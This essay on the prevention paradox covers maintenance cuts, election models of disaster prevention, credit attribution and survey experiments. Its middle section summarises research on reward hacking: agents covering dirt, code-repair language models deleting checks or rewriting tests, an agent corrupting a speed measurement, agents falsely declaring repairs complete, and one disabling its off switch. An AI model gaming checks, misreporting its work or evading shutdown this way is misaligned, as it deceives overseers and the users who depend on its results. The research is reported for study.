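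These choices reinforce themselves because hours are limited. A plant that improves gets closer to its target and has more time to improve further. In a plant under pressure to produce, people first give up breaks and work overtime, then start to skip maintenance. Output rises at first because the hours saved on maintenance go into production while the machines still run well. Later the machines deteriorate, output falls short of the target again and the pressure increases. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap.

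Because of the delay, cutting maintenance can look like a success. A hypothetical plant makes 10 units per hour of work. Each week its staff spend 32 hours on production, making 320 units, and 8 on maintenance, which is just enough to keep capability steady. A new manager cancels the maintenance, and weekly output jumps to 400. If capability then falls by 2% a month, output stays above the old level for a year, and the year's total is 12% higher than before. The manager gets a promotion, and the successor takes over a plant that makes 7.8 units an hour. It can make about 314 units a week if the successor continues to skip maintenance, or 251 if the successor resumes it. With a target of 320, the successor will find it very hard to resume maintenance.

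A manager who stays may not discover the mistake either. Repenning and Sterman describe managers who need the equivalent of six more hours of productive work per person each week and suspect that staff are slacking, so they increase the pressure. Staff find two hours by cutting breaks and web-surfing, and quietly take the other four from training and improvement. The managers see a gain of six hours and take it as proof that people had been holding back, though only two of those hours came from breaks and web-surfing. Months later, the cuts to training and improvement reduce output, and the managers think they have good reason to blame the staff again. Psychologists call the habit of blaming people's character instead of their situation the fundamental attribution error.

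Staff add to the confusion by hiding their shortcuts. Engineers at one company called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because each hid known defects, hoping that someone else's would be discovered first. Managers who later uncover such tricks trust their staff even less. Meanwhile, the company promotes people who save troubled projects at the last minute, and they then favour others like themselves. One project leader admitted that he or she had risen this way. A firm can therefore end up rewarding rescues without anyone deciding that they matter more than prevention.

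In 1991 the chemical company Du Pont found that it spent 10–30% more on maintenance, relative to plant value, than the industry's leaders, yet its plants ran 10–15% less of the time. To cut costs, managers had dropped planned maintenance, and the extra breakdowns then took up the mechanics' time. A team at the company built a simulation of the problem and turned it into a role-playing game. Players who invested in maintenance saw costs rise and running time fall before both improved. About 1,200 people had taken part by the end of 1992. Maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that had adopted the programme by the end of 1993, but rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that had not.

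British Petroleum's refinery in Lima, Ohio, adopted the game in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, an increase managers had learned to expect from the game. Pump failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998, and the average time between failures rose from 12 months to 58. Stopping the refinery from burning off butane took one team two weeks and cost $5,000, and it saved $1.5 million a year. The team's members had known how to do it for eight years but believed there was no time. BP had announced that it would close the refinery, but in 1998 another company agreed to buy it for $215 million and keep it open.

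These cases are encouraging, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from the game. Du Pont's plants did not adopt the programme at random, and those that did may have had keener managers. At Lima, the threat of closure also changed who stayed and how they worked. The fall from 640 pump failures a year to 131 is far too large to be chance, however, and managers could see within a few years that maintenance was working. If the same programme were preventing an explosion that happens once in a century, they would have no such trend to see, and the programme would be much harder to defend against the next round of cuts. Company-wide downsizing later weakened even Du Pont's successful programme.

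### Voters who do not know what they would get

Voters have even less opportunity than managers to see prevention at work, but a disaster gives them a chance to learn about their government. *Learning about Voter Rationality* (2023) argues that this alone can change election results. In its model, shocks alter what voters can find out about an incumbent, so rational voters change their votes without blaming anyone for the weather. Voters learn much more about a government's ability when it handles a flood well than when it raises a riverbank in a dry decade.

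In *To Act or not to Act?*, Fishman and Klunover (2020) study an incumbent who can pay to prevent a possible disaster. A competent incumbent knows the true risk, an incompetent one knows only the average risk, and voters don't know which kind they have. Prevention costs as much as the expected damage at average risk, so voters want it only when the true risk is higher. Everybody finds out whether the danger was real if the incumbent does nothing, but they may never find out if she acts. For example, a floodgate that stops all the water leaves no proof that there would have been a flood, while one that lets a little harmless water past does leave proof.

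Suppose first that voters look only at whether the policy seems to have been right. Let p′ be the true risk and y the chance that successful prevention leaves no proof. If the incumbent does nothing, she keeps her office when no disaster comes, with probability 1 − p′. If she acts, she keeps it when the danger proves real or when nobody can tell, with probability y + (1 − y)p′. Voters give her the benefit of the doubt in the unclear cases because they know that a competent incumbent acts more readily when the risk is high. A competent incumbent therefore acts when

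p′ > (1 − y)/(2 − y).

If the need for prevention always becomes known, the politician acts when the risk is above 50%. If it never does, her threshold is zero and she acts against almost any danger. In this case the prevention paradox protects her if she wastes money on precautions, so it doesn't always lead to too little prevention.

Voters do worse if they also consider what the policy reveals about the incumbent's competence. An incompetent incumbent has no information about the risk, so she makes the same choice every time. If she always acts, while a competent one acts only when the risk is high, acting becomes a sign of incompetence. Voters then replace anyone who acts, so incumbents stop acting. The reverse happens if she never acts. Fishman and Klunover prove that the only stable outcomes are for both kinds of incumbent to always act or for both to never act. In either case, the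 competent incumbent ignores what she knows about the risk.

Competence still matters to voters who look only at the policy itself, but less so as prevention hides more of the evidence. Suppose every level of risk is equally likely, and a term scores 1 if there is no disaster and no spending, and 0 if disaster strikes. A competent incumbent then averages 0.625 with these voters if the need for prevention always comes to light, but only 0.5 if it never does, the same as an incumbent who ignores the risk.

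*Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) models elections in which voters don't know politicians' motives. Prevention costs money up front and brings benefits over time. The voters are fully rational and are certain that incumbents spend less on prevention than is good for voters, yet they re-elect incumbents at very high rates and would punish any who spent more.

An invented example shows how all of this can be true at once. Incumbents and challengers each have an 80% chance of being honest. In each term the government spends either 10 or 30 on flood defences. If it spends 10, there is nothing worth stealing and the expected flood damage is 60, so the total cost to voters is 70. If it spends 30, an honest politician cuts the expected damage to 20, for a total of 50. A dishonest politician steals the extra 20 and leaves the expected damage at 60, for a total of 90. Spending 30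 therefore costs voters 58 on average, so they would be better off with the higher budget despite the risk of theft.

Floods are rare, so at the next election voters know what the government spent but can't tell whether the new walls are sound. Whoever wins will face no further election and will spend 30, so voters want an honest winner. A crook gains more than an honest politician from a large budget, so voters might lower the probability that a big-spending incumbent is honest to 50%. They would then expect the next term to cost 70 under the incumbent and 58 under the challenger, so they would vote for the challenger.

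Both kinds of incumbent foresee this and, if they value a second term enough, spend 10 in the first. Since honest and crooked incumbents behave alike, voters learn nothing about them from their low spending and have no reason to prefer the challenger. They therefore re-elect an incumbent who has just cost them 70 when the cost could have been 58. Voters can't fix this by promising to re-elect big spenders, because by election day the money has been spent and breaking the promise would be in their interest.

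The example relies on voters suspecting big spenders. With the same numbers, a better outcome is also possible, in which every incumbent spends 30 and voters re-elect them all, so distrust can sustain itself but doesn't have to arise. The example also assumes that voters have no other way to judge motives or see where the money goes. An audit that made theft impossible would remove the reason to suspect a large budget.

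Some experimental evidence supports the role of distrust. UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?* describes a game that thirty students played for real money in groups of five. Leaders knew what it would cost to prevent a simulated disaster and reported a figure to the citizens, who decided whether to contribute. When leaders stood to gain from exaggerating the cost, citizens trusted them less and contributed less. The experiment's paper, *Who Do You Trust?*, contrasts this explanation with the idea that people hesitate because they find the problem too complex. The players chose how much to pay but did not hold elections, so the game tests the distrust in Gailmard and Patty's model but not its effect on votes. Talbot Andrews, one of the researchers, cites a mayor in Oklahoma who obtained disaster-prevention funds while giving few details of how he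 would use them, and embezzled four million dollars.

Waiting for a disaster can be cheaper than preventing it. Forand (2015), in *Useless Prevention vs. Costly Remediation*, models a government that funds an agency which knows how serious its problem is and can divert the money. A serious problem causes disasters at random until somebody spends enough to solve it. Suppose 100 agencies each ask for 10 to prevent a disaster, but only 5 face a real danger. Funding them all costs 1,000. If the government waits, each of the 5 has one disaster, which costs 100 and proves that the agency needs its 10, for a total of 550. Prevention becomes cheaper only when a disaster costs more than 190. A government that pays after disasters may therefore be paying to learn which agencies need the money, though this is a weak justification when the disaster kills people or happens only once.

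### Credit for a harm that did not happen

A difference-based score could in principle reward prevention without rewarding luck. Suppose an accident costs $50 million. The team in the earlier example, which cuts its yearly accident risk from 2% to 1%, then prevents $500,000 of expected damage a year, and the employer can credit it with that sum whether or not an accident happens. But the employer has to know both risks, and would need more than a century to estimate them from the team's own record.

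Engineers can sometimes estimate such risks by testing parts until they fail, and employers can compare places that took a precaution with places that did not. At Du Pont, costs fell by 20% with the programme and rose by 7% at the 23 other plants, which did not have it and served as a baseline. If the plants were otherwise alike, the programme accounts for the gap of 27 percentage points. People who receive the credit have a reason to exaggerate the danger if they also supply the baseline, a familiar weakness of contracts that pay for estimated savings.

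*The Curse of Intangibility*, a work in progress by Todd Cherry and a co-author, distinguishes the difficulty of telling prevention's results apart from noise and the difficulty of attributing those results to a cause. Attribution can remain difficult even when the employer knows every risk exactly. In "Preemptive Prevention" (2000), the philosopher John Collins describes a person catching a ball that is flying towards a window. A second person, reaching for the ball just behind the first, would have caught it otherwise. It seems natural to say that the catch saved the window, yet the window would have been just as safe without it. If we replace the second person with a brick wall, giving the catcher any credit seems much odder, although the window is no safer than before.

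The same problem affects any workplace with a backup. Suppose a chemical leak would certainly happen without safeguards and would cause 100 units of damage. An inspection crew stops 95% of leaks, and an automatic valve stops 90% of those that get past the crew.

| Safeguards in place | Expected damage |
|---|---|
| Crew and valve | 0.5 |
| Crew only | 5 |
| Valve only | 10 |
| Neither | 100 |

Without the crew, damage would rise from 0.5 to 10, so the crew's difference-based score is 9.5. The valve's score is 4.5. Together they prevent damage of 99.5, but their separate scores add up to only 14. A manager who scrapped both because each seemed to contribute little would lose nearly all the protection. The manager could avoid this mistake by scrapping one and recalculating the other's score, since the crew's score rises to 95 once the valve is gone.

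The manager could instead divide the whole 99.5 between them. One way is to average what each safeguard prevents when it is added first and when it is added second. The crew prevents 95 if added first and 9.5 if added second, so its share is 52.25 and the valve's is 47.25. These shares add up to the total, but they are a poor guide to whether the crew is worth keeping. If the crew costs 20 and the valve will stay in any case, the plant would save money without the crew, which prevents only 9.5 more damage. The right figure depends on whether the manager is deciding what to keep or how to divide a reward.

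Under either method, a crew that also maintains the valve could raise its score by neglecting it. If the valve stops working, the crew's credit rises to 95, although its inspections are no better and expected damage rises from 0.5 to 5. The manager could prevent this by setting the baseline in advance, on the assumption that the valve works as designed. The crew would then gain nothing from a broken valve, but if the valve failed for a reason other than neglect, the crew would get only a small part of the credit for the leaks it stopped.

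## Experiments with learning agents

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used thought experiments about an office cleaning robot to suggest how learning agents might respond to the two kinds of score. A robot rewarded for cleaning up messes might create messes on purpose. One rewarded for not seeing any messes might close its eyes, or it could cover them with something it can't see through or hide from people who might point out a new kind of mess. Amodei and colleagues noted that most work on the problem so far had been theoretical, and they called for experiments.

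Rewarding a robot for each mess it cleans gives it a reason to make messes, even if the count of cleanings is perfectly accurate. Rewarding it for a clean floor removes that reason but gives it a reason to tamper with whatever checks the floor. For example, it could close its eyes so that it detects no messes, while leaving the floor as it is. Capping the reward doesn't prevent this tampering, because the robot can reach the cap with its eyes closed.

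Designers can rarely find a proxy that no behaviour could exploit. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions hackable if some change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other. Suppose that a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen are each worth 1 to the owner, but a robot gets a reward of 1 for cleaning the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen. If the robot either cleans a room or leaves it, no change can raise its reward while lowering the value of its work. If it can also act at random, it could switch from always cleaning only the kitchen to cleaning only the attic, half the time. This would raise its average reward from 0 to 0.5 but lower the average value to the owner from 1 to 0.5. Skalse and colleagues proved that, once random behaviour is allowed, two reward functions are always hackable unless they rank all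 behaviour the same way or one of them gives all behaviour the same score. The definition also covers tampering with sensors. The proof does not show that a learning agent will find a way to exploit the proxy.

### Putting the vase back

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, built a small simulated world in which a conveyor belt carries a vase towards its end, where the vase will break. The agent has 20 steps and earns 50 for taking the vase off the belt. It also pays a penalty for side effects, which is meant to stop agents from doing unnecessary damage while they work. At each step it receives

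r − β·d(s, s′)

where r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the current state s is from a baseline state s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

One natural baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start, in which case the vase breaks. After rescuing the vase, the agent therefore keeps incurring a penalty because the vase is intact rather than broken. Once it has collected its reward of 50, it can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

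For example, suppose the penalty is 1 per step and the agent takes the vase off at its second step. If it leaves the vase there for the remaining 18 steps, it earns 32. If it puts the vase back after one step, it earns about 49. A smaller penalty doesn't solve the problem. Moving doesn't reduce the agent's reward, so even a tiny penalty gives it a reason to put the vase back. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that worked best for each version of the penalty, but several versions still failed.

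The versions differ in how they measure distance from the baseline. Unreachability is the difficulty of getting to the baseline state from the current one. Relative reachability measures how much harder it has become to reach each possible state, averaged over all states. Attainable utility measures how much the agent's ability to earn various other rewards has changed. A designer can choose whether taking longer to reach a state counts as a difference. For the last two measures, the designer can also choose whether to penalise only losses or any change. The table shows what the agent did when the baseline was doing nothing from the start.

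| Measure of distance | Delays count | Delays do not count |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Put the vase back | Left it off |
| Relative reachability, losses only | Put the vase back | Left it off |
| Relative reachability, any change | Put the vase back | Put the vase back |
| Attainable utility, losses only | Sometimes put it back | Not tested |
| Attainable utility, any change | Put the vase back | Not tested |

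An agent with an intact vase can still break it later, so it has lost no options. If the penalty counts only lost options and not delays, the agent has no penalty to avoid by breaking the vase. Relative reachability in this form also did well in the other side-effect tests. But in a test where the agent could disable its own off switch, it did so, because staying on only added to what it could reach.

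The agent put the vase back, but not in order to rescue it again, so this isn't manufactured harm. Without any penalty it nearly always left the vase safe, scoring 0.98 on a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour. The experiment shows a different weakness of rewarding a rescue event. Once the agent has received the reward, it gains nothing more from keeping the rescued object safe, and even a slight incentive can make it undo the rescue.

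Two other baselines prevented this under every measure. One was the starting state, in which the vase was intact, so letting it break counted as a departure. The other, the stepwise baseline, is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing for just the last step. The agent is penalized once for taking the vase off the belt, and from then on doing nothing leaves the vase safe.

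The stepwise baseline also discourages agents from undoing some effects that people would want undone. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door to go to the store. If the agent leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door.

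An agent should undo its side effects but not the result it was asked for, and the penalty applies to both alike. Krakovna and colleagues therefore suggest using the task reward to protect the result. The designer again bases the penalty on a comparison with a world where the agent did nothing from the start, but replaces the event-based reward for taking the vase off the belt with a state-based reward for every state in which the vase is intact. If each step with an intact vase earns 3 and the penalty is still 1, the agent gains 2 per step by keeping the vase safe and loses that gain if it puts the vase back. This works only if the reward is larger than the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues did not test the approach on the conveyor belt, but their argument is simple enough that a test would probably add little.

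### Taking food from a diner

In another test from 2018, the belt carries a plate of sushi to a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square. The agent can get there just as quickly whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt, so the task itself gives it no reason to touch the food.

The starting-state baseline, which had kept the vase safe, now made the agent take the sushi. Under both relative reachability and attainable utility, the agent's performance was 0, because eaten sushi departs from the starting state as much as a broken vase does. With either do-nothing baseline, performance was close to 1. Agents with no penalty scored 0.8, since they had no reason either to take the sushi or to avoid it. Unreachability with the starting-state baseline also avoided interference, but only because nothing the agent did could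 restore the starting state, so the penalty was always at its maximum and had no influence on behaviour.

In their 2020 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues gave the agent an extra reward for remaining able to carry out possible future tasks. An agent that breaks a vase can't put flowers in it later, so the reward discourages breakage. It also encourages the agent to protect the sushi from the diner, because future tasks might involve sushi. The researchers compared this reward with a version that included a do-nothing baseline and counted how often the agent interfered.

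| Extra reward | Interference per episode, exact calculation | Interference per episode, neural-network estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0.64 |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0.05 |

The baseline works by imagining a second agent that has done nothing so far. The real agent gets credit for a future task only when both have completed it. If the task would take the real agent n steps and the idle one n′ steps, and nothing in the world is random, the credit is

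γ<sup>max(n, n′)</sup>

with γ the discount factor. Being better placed than the idle agent therefore earns nothing. The diner eats the sushi if the agent is idle, so the idle agent can never complete a task that needs it, and saving the sushi brings no credit. Krakovna and colleagues proved that in a world without randomness, no behaviour earns more of this extra reward than following the default. The baseline didn't make the agent any more careless, since it caused as many side effects in the other tests with the baseline as without it.

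The same rule gives the agent no credit for preventing a harm that would happen by default. The vase and the sushi travel on the same kind of belt, and each is lost unless the agent steps in. People want the vase saved and the sushi left alone because of what the objects are for, but the extra reward doesn't depend on that. A do-nothing baseline can stop an agent from interfering, but the designer still has to specify which harms the agent should prevent.

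The default can also be difficult to define. Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot carrying a heavy box may do damage if it suddenly stops. In a similar example from the 2018 paper, a car on a winding road will crash if the driver does nothing, so an agent driving it is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car. Chance adds another difficulty. Suppose a visitor knocks over a vase on one visit in ten. For the agent to avoid both interfering with the visitor and breaking the vase on its own, it would need to know what would happen on this particular visit, and it's unclear how it could know this outside a simulation.

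### Covering the dirt

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tested something close to the robot that closes its eyes. The world is a 5-by-5 grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. In 40 steps, the agent can move, pick up one patch at a time, drop it in the bin, or cover dirt with a rug. A simple sensor counts the cells that are empty or covered. The count starts at 20 and can reach 24, because the sensor never counts the bin.

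The agent learned only from changes in the sensor's count and potential-based hints that guided it towards dirt and the bin. In its final run, after 500 practice episodes, it covered two patches and ended with a sensor score of 23 and nothing in the bin. That score means a third patch had also disappeared from view. The agent had presumably picked it up and not delivered it, although Osei's tally of exploits for this run lists only two.

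Osei then trained another agent with a penalty of 2 each time it covered dirt, and the same penalty if it was still carrying dirt at the end. This agent also finished with a sensor score of 23, but it put two of the four patches in the bin and covered none. The sensor score therefore did not distinguish the two agents. Osei had found the same with hand-written policies on 20 random layouts, where one that covered dirt averaged 24.0 on the sensor and one that delivered dirt averaged 23.9.

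In this world, the rise in the sensor score always equals the number of disposals plus the number of exploits. For the agent with the added penalty, the rise was 3, from two disposals and one exploit. The agent had covered nothing, so it must have been carrying a patch when time ran out, although Osei describes its final policy as free of both kinds of exploit. The equation also implies that if a designer allowed at most K exploits per episode, disposals could fall short of this rise by at most K. Osei has not yet trained an agent under such a limit.

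The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the penalty, because the second agent also had 800 practice episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version of the method, the program accidentally overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's real performance fell back towards that of the agent without the penalty, which suggests that the demonstrations were essential. Osei also trained both agents on a single layout, so the results may not hold on others.

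The penalty also depends on information that the sensor lacks. Penalizing the agent for covering dirt requires a way to detect the covering, and a designer who had one could simply count covered cells as dirty. Where constant checking would take too many resources, Amodei and colleagues suggest basing the real reward on occasional thorough inspections, so that the agent no longer gains reward by hiding a mess under a rug.

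The paper calls disposals the "true" reward, but they are an event-based score. This is safe here because the agent cannot make dirt or take it back out of the bin, so it can never make more than four disposals. If it could empty the bin onto the floor, it could earn more "true" reward by disposing of the same dirt again, as Russell and Norvig warned.

### Language models that repair software

Language models that repair software have tampered with the checks on their work in much the same way. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Code Repair*, Zhu, Karpovich and colleagues (2025) trained a model at LinkedIn to fix programs that failed to build, with a reward of 1 for each successful build. After 1,000 training steps, its success rate on test problems had risen from 17% to 24%. After 3,000 steps, it reached 65%, but the agent had achieved this by removing the code that checked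 the program. The training setup omitted an automated reviewer that the company's full system used to look for missing tests.

The models in *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) earned reward for code that passed a set of tests, and they were allowed to edit the tests but not told to. Many tried this from the first training step but failed, because they wrote new tests that their own code couldn't pass. They then turned to solving the problems honestly. After about 25 steps, when that brought no further reward, they went back to rewriting the tests and succeeded, which anyone who stopped watching during the honest phase would have missed.

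A score that measures improvement over a baseline allows the same kind of cheating. In *InferenceBench* (2026), agents try to make a language model run faster than a baseline version. One agent subverted the measurement, so its server reported 118 million tokens (word fragments) per second. The server still passed the quality check, with 122 correct answers out of 500 when 121.6 were required.

These agents left faults in place or corrupted a measurement, but did not create faults to be rewarded for fixing them. Other agents leave faults without any sign of cheating. In *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), agents had to repair running software in 3,000 trials. On tasks with several faults, agents made only part of the necessary repair in 595 trials, and in 549 of those they declared the job complete. The agents couldn't see the checks that graded them and weren't trained on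 the results, so many may have misjudged whether they had finished.

Credit for handling faults can also be a poor measure of the service users get. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) gave agents credit for recognising, locating and repairing about sixty faults per run. They separately measured how much slow or failed service users experienced, compared with a run in which no agent acted. A simple rule-based program earned the second-highest credit, 33.5 out of 100, but users had 11% more bad service than in the run with no agent. The agent that reduced bad service the most, by 23%, earned only 21.0. Faults arrived on a fixed schedule, so no agent could earn credit by causing more of them.

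*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) describes the closest case to manufactured harm. It studies a reward for correcting a flawed first answer, which a model can exploit by making its first answer worse. The researchers report that they had seen this happen in their own code. In their published runs, first answers became more accurate, but they also did so in a comparison version without the reward, so the result does not show how the reward affected them. *MusaCoder* (2026), which trains a model to write programs for graphics chips, anticipates the same problem. It argues that rewarding only the final version would encourage weak first attempts followed by heavy repair, so it ties the reward mainly to the first attempt.

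Some training methods create faults on purpose. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), one agent plants bugs for another to fix. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) rewards the bug-maker when the fixer succeeds in some attempts but not all. Because both methods assign an agent to create faults, neither tests whether rewarding repairs would lead an agent to create faults unasked. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) gives a fixer no reward if its repair breaks any test the program used to pass. This rule discourages new damage, but the fixer receives a program that is already faulty, so it has no chance to create the original fault.

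None of these experiments isolates the effect of rewarding fixes. A direct test would give copies of one model the same software and the same freedom to introduce faults. It would reward some copies for each fault fixed and others for each hour the software worked, then count the faults each group introduced or ignored. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done this.

### What small worlds can and cannot show

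A small world works well for showing that a scoring rule has a flaw. One agent that takes the sushi is enough to refute the claim that a penalty makes agents leave other people's property alone. In the 2020 experiments, every agent that used exact calculations learned the policy that a direct calculation had identified as best, so the flaw was in the reward, not the learning. Passing such tests proves much less, since the stepwise baseline passed the vase and sushi tests in 2018, and two years later the open-door example showed another way it could fail.

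Experiments in small worlds are weak evidence of how often agents will cheat elsewhere. Osei gave the agent only six possible actions, one of which was covering dirt, so random exploration would soon find it. A household robot would have to discover for itself that a rug hides dirt from the sensor, but it would also have far more possible tricks to discover. *BAITBENCH* (2026) comes closer to measuring frequency. It planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and found that agents took them in 20.8% to 76.1% of cases, depending on the model. Instructions to produce valid work lowered the rate by only about six percentage points. These figures show that capable agents often take a shortcut when one is available, but they don't measure how often shortcuts are available in ordinary work.

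Some remedies may also be practical only in small worlds. Relative reachability compares every state with every other, so a world with 1,000 states has about a million pairs. In the 2020 experiments, the exact method ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. The neural-network version could handle the puzzle, but the agent using it still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without the extra reward.

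The people in these gridworlds don't respond to what the agent does. The diner never complains about the missing sushi, and nobody looks under the rug. Real people might notice and stop the agent, or they might see only the rescue and reward it. Gridworld experiments can't show which is more likely.

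## Experiments on how people credit prevention

To give credit for prevention, people have to imagine a harm that did not occur. Psychologists have tested how well they do this, usually by describing a danger and a precaution to volunteers and asking for a rating. Volunteers often undervalue a precaution when they judge it by itself, but the results depend heavily on how researchers ask the question.

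### The dam that held

Kominsky, Reardon and Bonawitz (2021), in *If it works we didn’t need it*, gave American volunteers two stories. In one, a town whose dam may fail starts a costly construction project that displaces half the residents. In the other, a power company imposes rolling blackouts in the hottest weeks of the year to avoid starting wildfires. Volunteers rated each measure once before they knew the outcome and once afterwards, on a scale from 0 (didn't do enough) through 50 (appropriate) to 100 (a complete overreaction).

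In Experiment 1, half of the 320 volunteers read that the risk was high and half that it was low. Those told it was low rated the measures as more excessive. The work on the dam averaged 76.2 at low risk and 55.5 at high risk, and the blackouts averaged 71.4 at low risk and 62.4 at high risk. But every average was above 50, so volunteers leaned towards calling the measures excessive even when the risk was high. They may have been right, since moving half a town is a drastic step and, as Kominsky and colleagues point out, the stories had no objectively correct answer.

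Experiment 2 had 321 volunteers. Once they knew the outcome, they gave successful measures an average rating of 56.9 and failed ones 42.0. It made no detectable difference whether a measure aimed to prevent the disaster or only to limit the damage.

Ratings of 42 and 57 are both mild criticisms, the first that a measure did slightly too little and the second that it did slightly too much, so they do not show that people give more credit for failure. Before the outcome, ratings in Experiment 2 averaged about 65 (71.1 at low risk and 58.4 at high risk). The average fell to 57 among volunteers who learned that the measure had worked and to 42 among those who learned that it had failed, so success did not make the measures look worse than they had in advance. These results only partly support the prevention paradox. The volunteers thought the precautions excessive from the start, and success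 changed their minds less than failure did.

Kominsky and colleagues explain the high ratings by which few outcomes people consider, since nobody can imagine everything that might happen. According to one theory, people think too readily of extreme outcomes, which would make them favour precautions even against unlikely disasters. According to another, people mostly think of outcomes that are both likely and good, so they rarely picture the dam giving way until it does. The ratings fit the second theory better, although the disasters in the stories may not have been extreme enough to test the first theory fairly.

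In Experiment 1, volunteers judged successful measures less harshly, giving them lower ratings, when the story explicitly linked the measure to the outcome, though the averages stayed above 50. A maintenance crew could apply this by recording what its work did, such as how high the water rose against a wall it had repaired.

In Experiment 3, all 481 volunteers read the high-risk stories, and some then learned what would have happened without the measure. Those who learned that nothing bad would have happened moved 4.8 points towards "overreaction". Those who learned that disaster would have struck moved 3.3 points the other way, too little to distinguish from no change. Difference-based scores depend on this information, so it is discouraging that volunteers hardly used it even when they were given it with no uncertainty. However, they had little room to move, since the same stories had average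 ratings only about nine points above "appropriate" in Experiment 1.

Some of the counterfactuals were deliberately absurd. In one, Poseidon comes out of the water, saves the dam himself and gives everyone horses. A counterfactual's realism had no detectable effect on the ratings. The volunteers may have accepted whatever the story told them, which people are less likely to do when a government describes the disaster it averted.

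Kominsky and colleagues excluded anyone who gave a wrong answer to factual questions about the stories, as they had announced in advance. This removed 32% of participants in Experiment 1, 49% in Experiment 2 and 8% in Experiment 3. The loss of half the participants in Experiment 2 is a serious weakness. Those who remained had understood the stories but may not be typical, and the comparison could be biased if the people excluded after reading about a success differed from those excluded after reading about a failure. However, the gap between successful and failed measures also appeared in Experiment 1, where a smaller share of participants was excluded.

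A later paper, *Intuitive Judgments of “Overreaction” and Their Relationship to Compliance with Public Health* (2021), adds a survey of 450 Americans about real measures against Covid-19. The more people considered the measures an overreaction, the more they reported disobeying them. The researchers acknowledge in SSRC's *When you do it right it looks like you’re overreacting* (2021) that this is only a correlation. People who had already broken the rules would have a good reason to call them excessive.

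### One option at a time, or two side by side

In *Prevention praised, cure preferred*, Meertens, Van de Gaar and colleagues (2013) described a fictional professor who had developed either a course to help smokers quit or an operation for lung cancer. In their first study, 82 train passengers in the Netherlands each read about only one of the two, so none had to choose between prevention and cure. The passengers valued the operation more, even though both cost the same per life saved.

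| | Course | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per person | €375 | €3,750 |
| People treated per life saved | 40 | 4 |
| Cost per life saved | €15,000 | €15,000 |
| Average appreciation, from 1 to 5 | 3.18 | 3.77 |
| Share that health insurance should pay | 47% | 63% |

The passengers might have admired surgery more than training courses for reasons unrelated to prevention. Meertens and colleagues therefore ran a second study with 122 online volunteers and replaced the course with an anti-smoking pill. The gap in appreciation narrowed from 0.59 to 0.45. Volunteers wanted insurance to pay 56% of the cost of the pill and 78% of the cost of the operation, but answers to other questions about money were mixed.

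After rating one option, the same people said whether they would give more insurance money to prevention or to the operation. On a scale from 1 (prevention) to 5 (the operation), the averages were 2.68 in the first study and 2.55 in the second, so both groups now leaned towards prevention. This was a single question, and its only description of the option they hadn't read about was that it had very good results.

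Corso, Hammitt and colleagues (2002), in *Assessing Preferences for Prevention versus Treatment Using Willingness to Pay*, found a larger gap in a survey of 1,104 Americans. Half said what they would pay for prevention, and half what they would pay for a treatment that reduced the risk of death by the same amount. The averages were $223 for prevention and $665 for treatment. Yet when asked to choose between a preventive programme and a treatment that cost the same and saved as many lives, more than 70% chose prevention.

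Meertens and colleagues explain such reversals using work by the behavioural scientist Christopher Hsee. Some qualities are easy to judge in isolation, while others need a comparison. A dying patient's need for an operation is obviously urgent. But without seeing an alternative, few people know whether €15,000 is a low price for saving a life, or how much better it is to avoid cancer than to survive it. A person who judges one option alone will therefore rely more on urgency, which favours the cure.

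The data give this explanation some support. People considered the operation more urgent, and this accounted for about 30% of the gap in appreciation among the train passengers. But people rated urgency after rating the professor, so some may have called the operation urgent because they already admired it.

The two options also differed in their odds of success. The operation saved one patient in four and the course one smoker in 40, and Meertens and colleagues could not rule out that people were reacting to these odds. They reply that the difference is typical of prevention, because most people who take part would never have had the disease. However, the story left out a benefit of the course. Of every 1,000 smokers who took it, 300 quit, which prevented 25 deaths from lung cancer, but quitting would also have lowered all 300 people's risk of heart disease. Someone who took this into account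 should have valued the course more than the operation.

A recent Dutch experiment seems to contradict these results. Meulman, Rotteveel and colleagues (2026), in *What Value Do Dutch Citizens Place on Health Interventions…*, had 614 adults choose between two health programmes twelve times. The programmes differed in the healthy years of life they added, how they divided these between rich and poor, how much they raised insurance premiums, and whether they prevented or cured illness. On average, respondents would give up 12,241 healthy years, spread over 10,000 patients, or pay €34.25 more a year in premiums to have prevention instead of cure. A preventive programme that added about 38,000 healthy years was therefore as attractive as a cure that added 50,000.

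The average makes a strong preference for prevention look more common than it was. The preference came mainly from about a quarter of the respondents, who would pay €203 a year for prevention, and it was not statistically significant among the rest. Whether a programme prevented or cured illness was also the least important of its four features, with 8% of the total weight, compared with 41% for the division between rich and poor.

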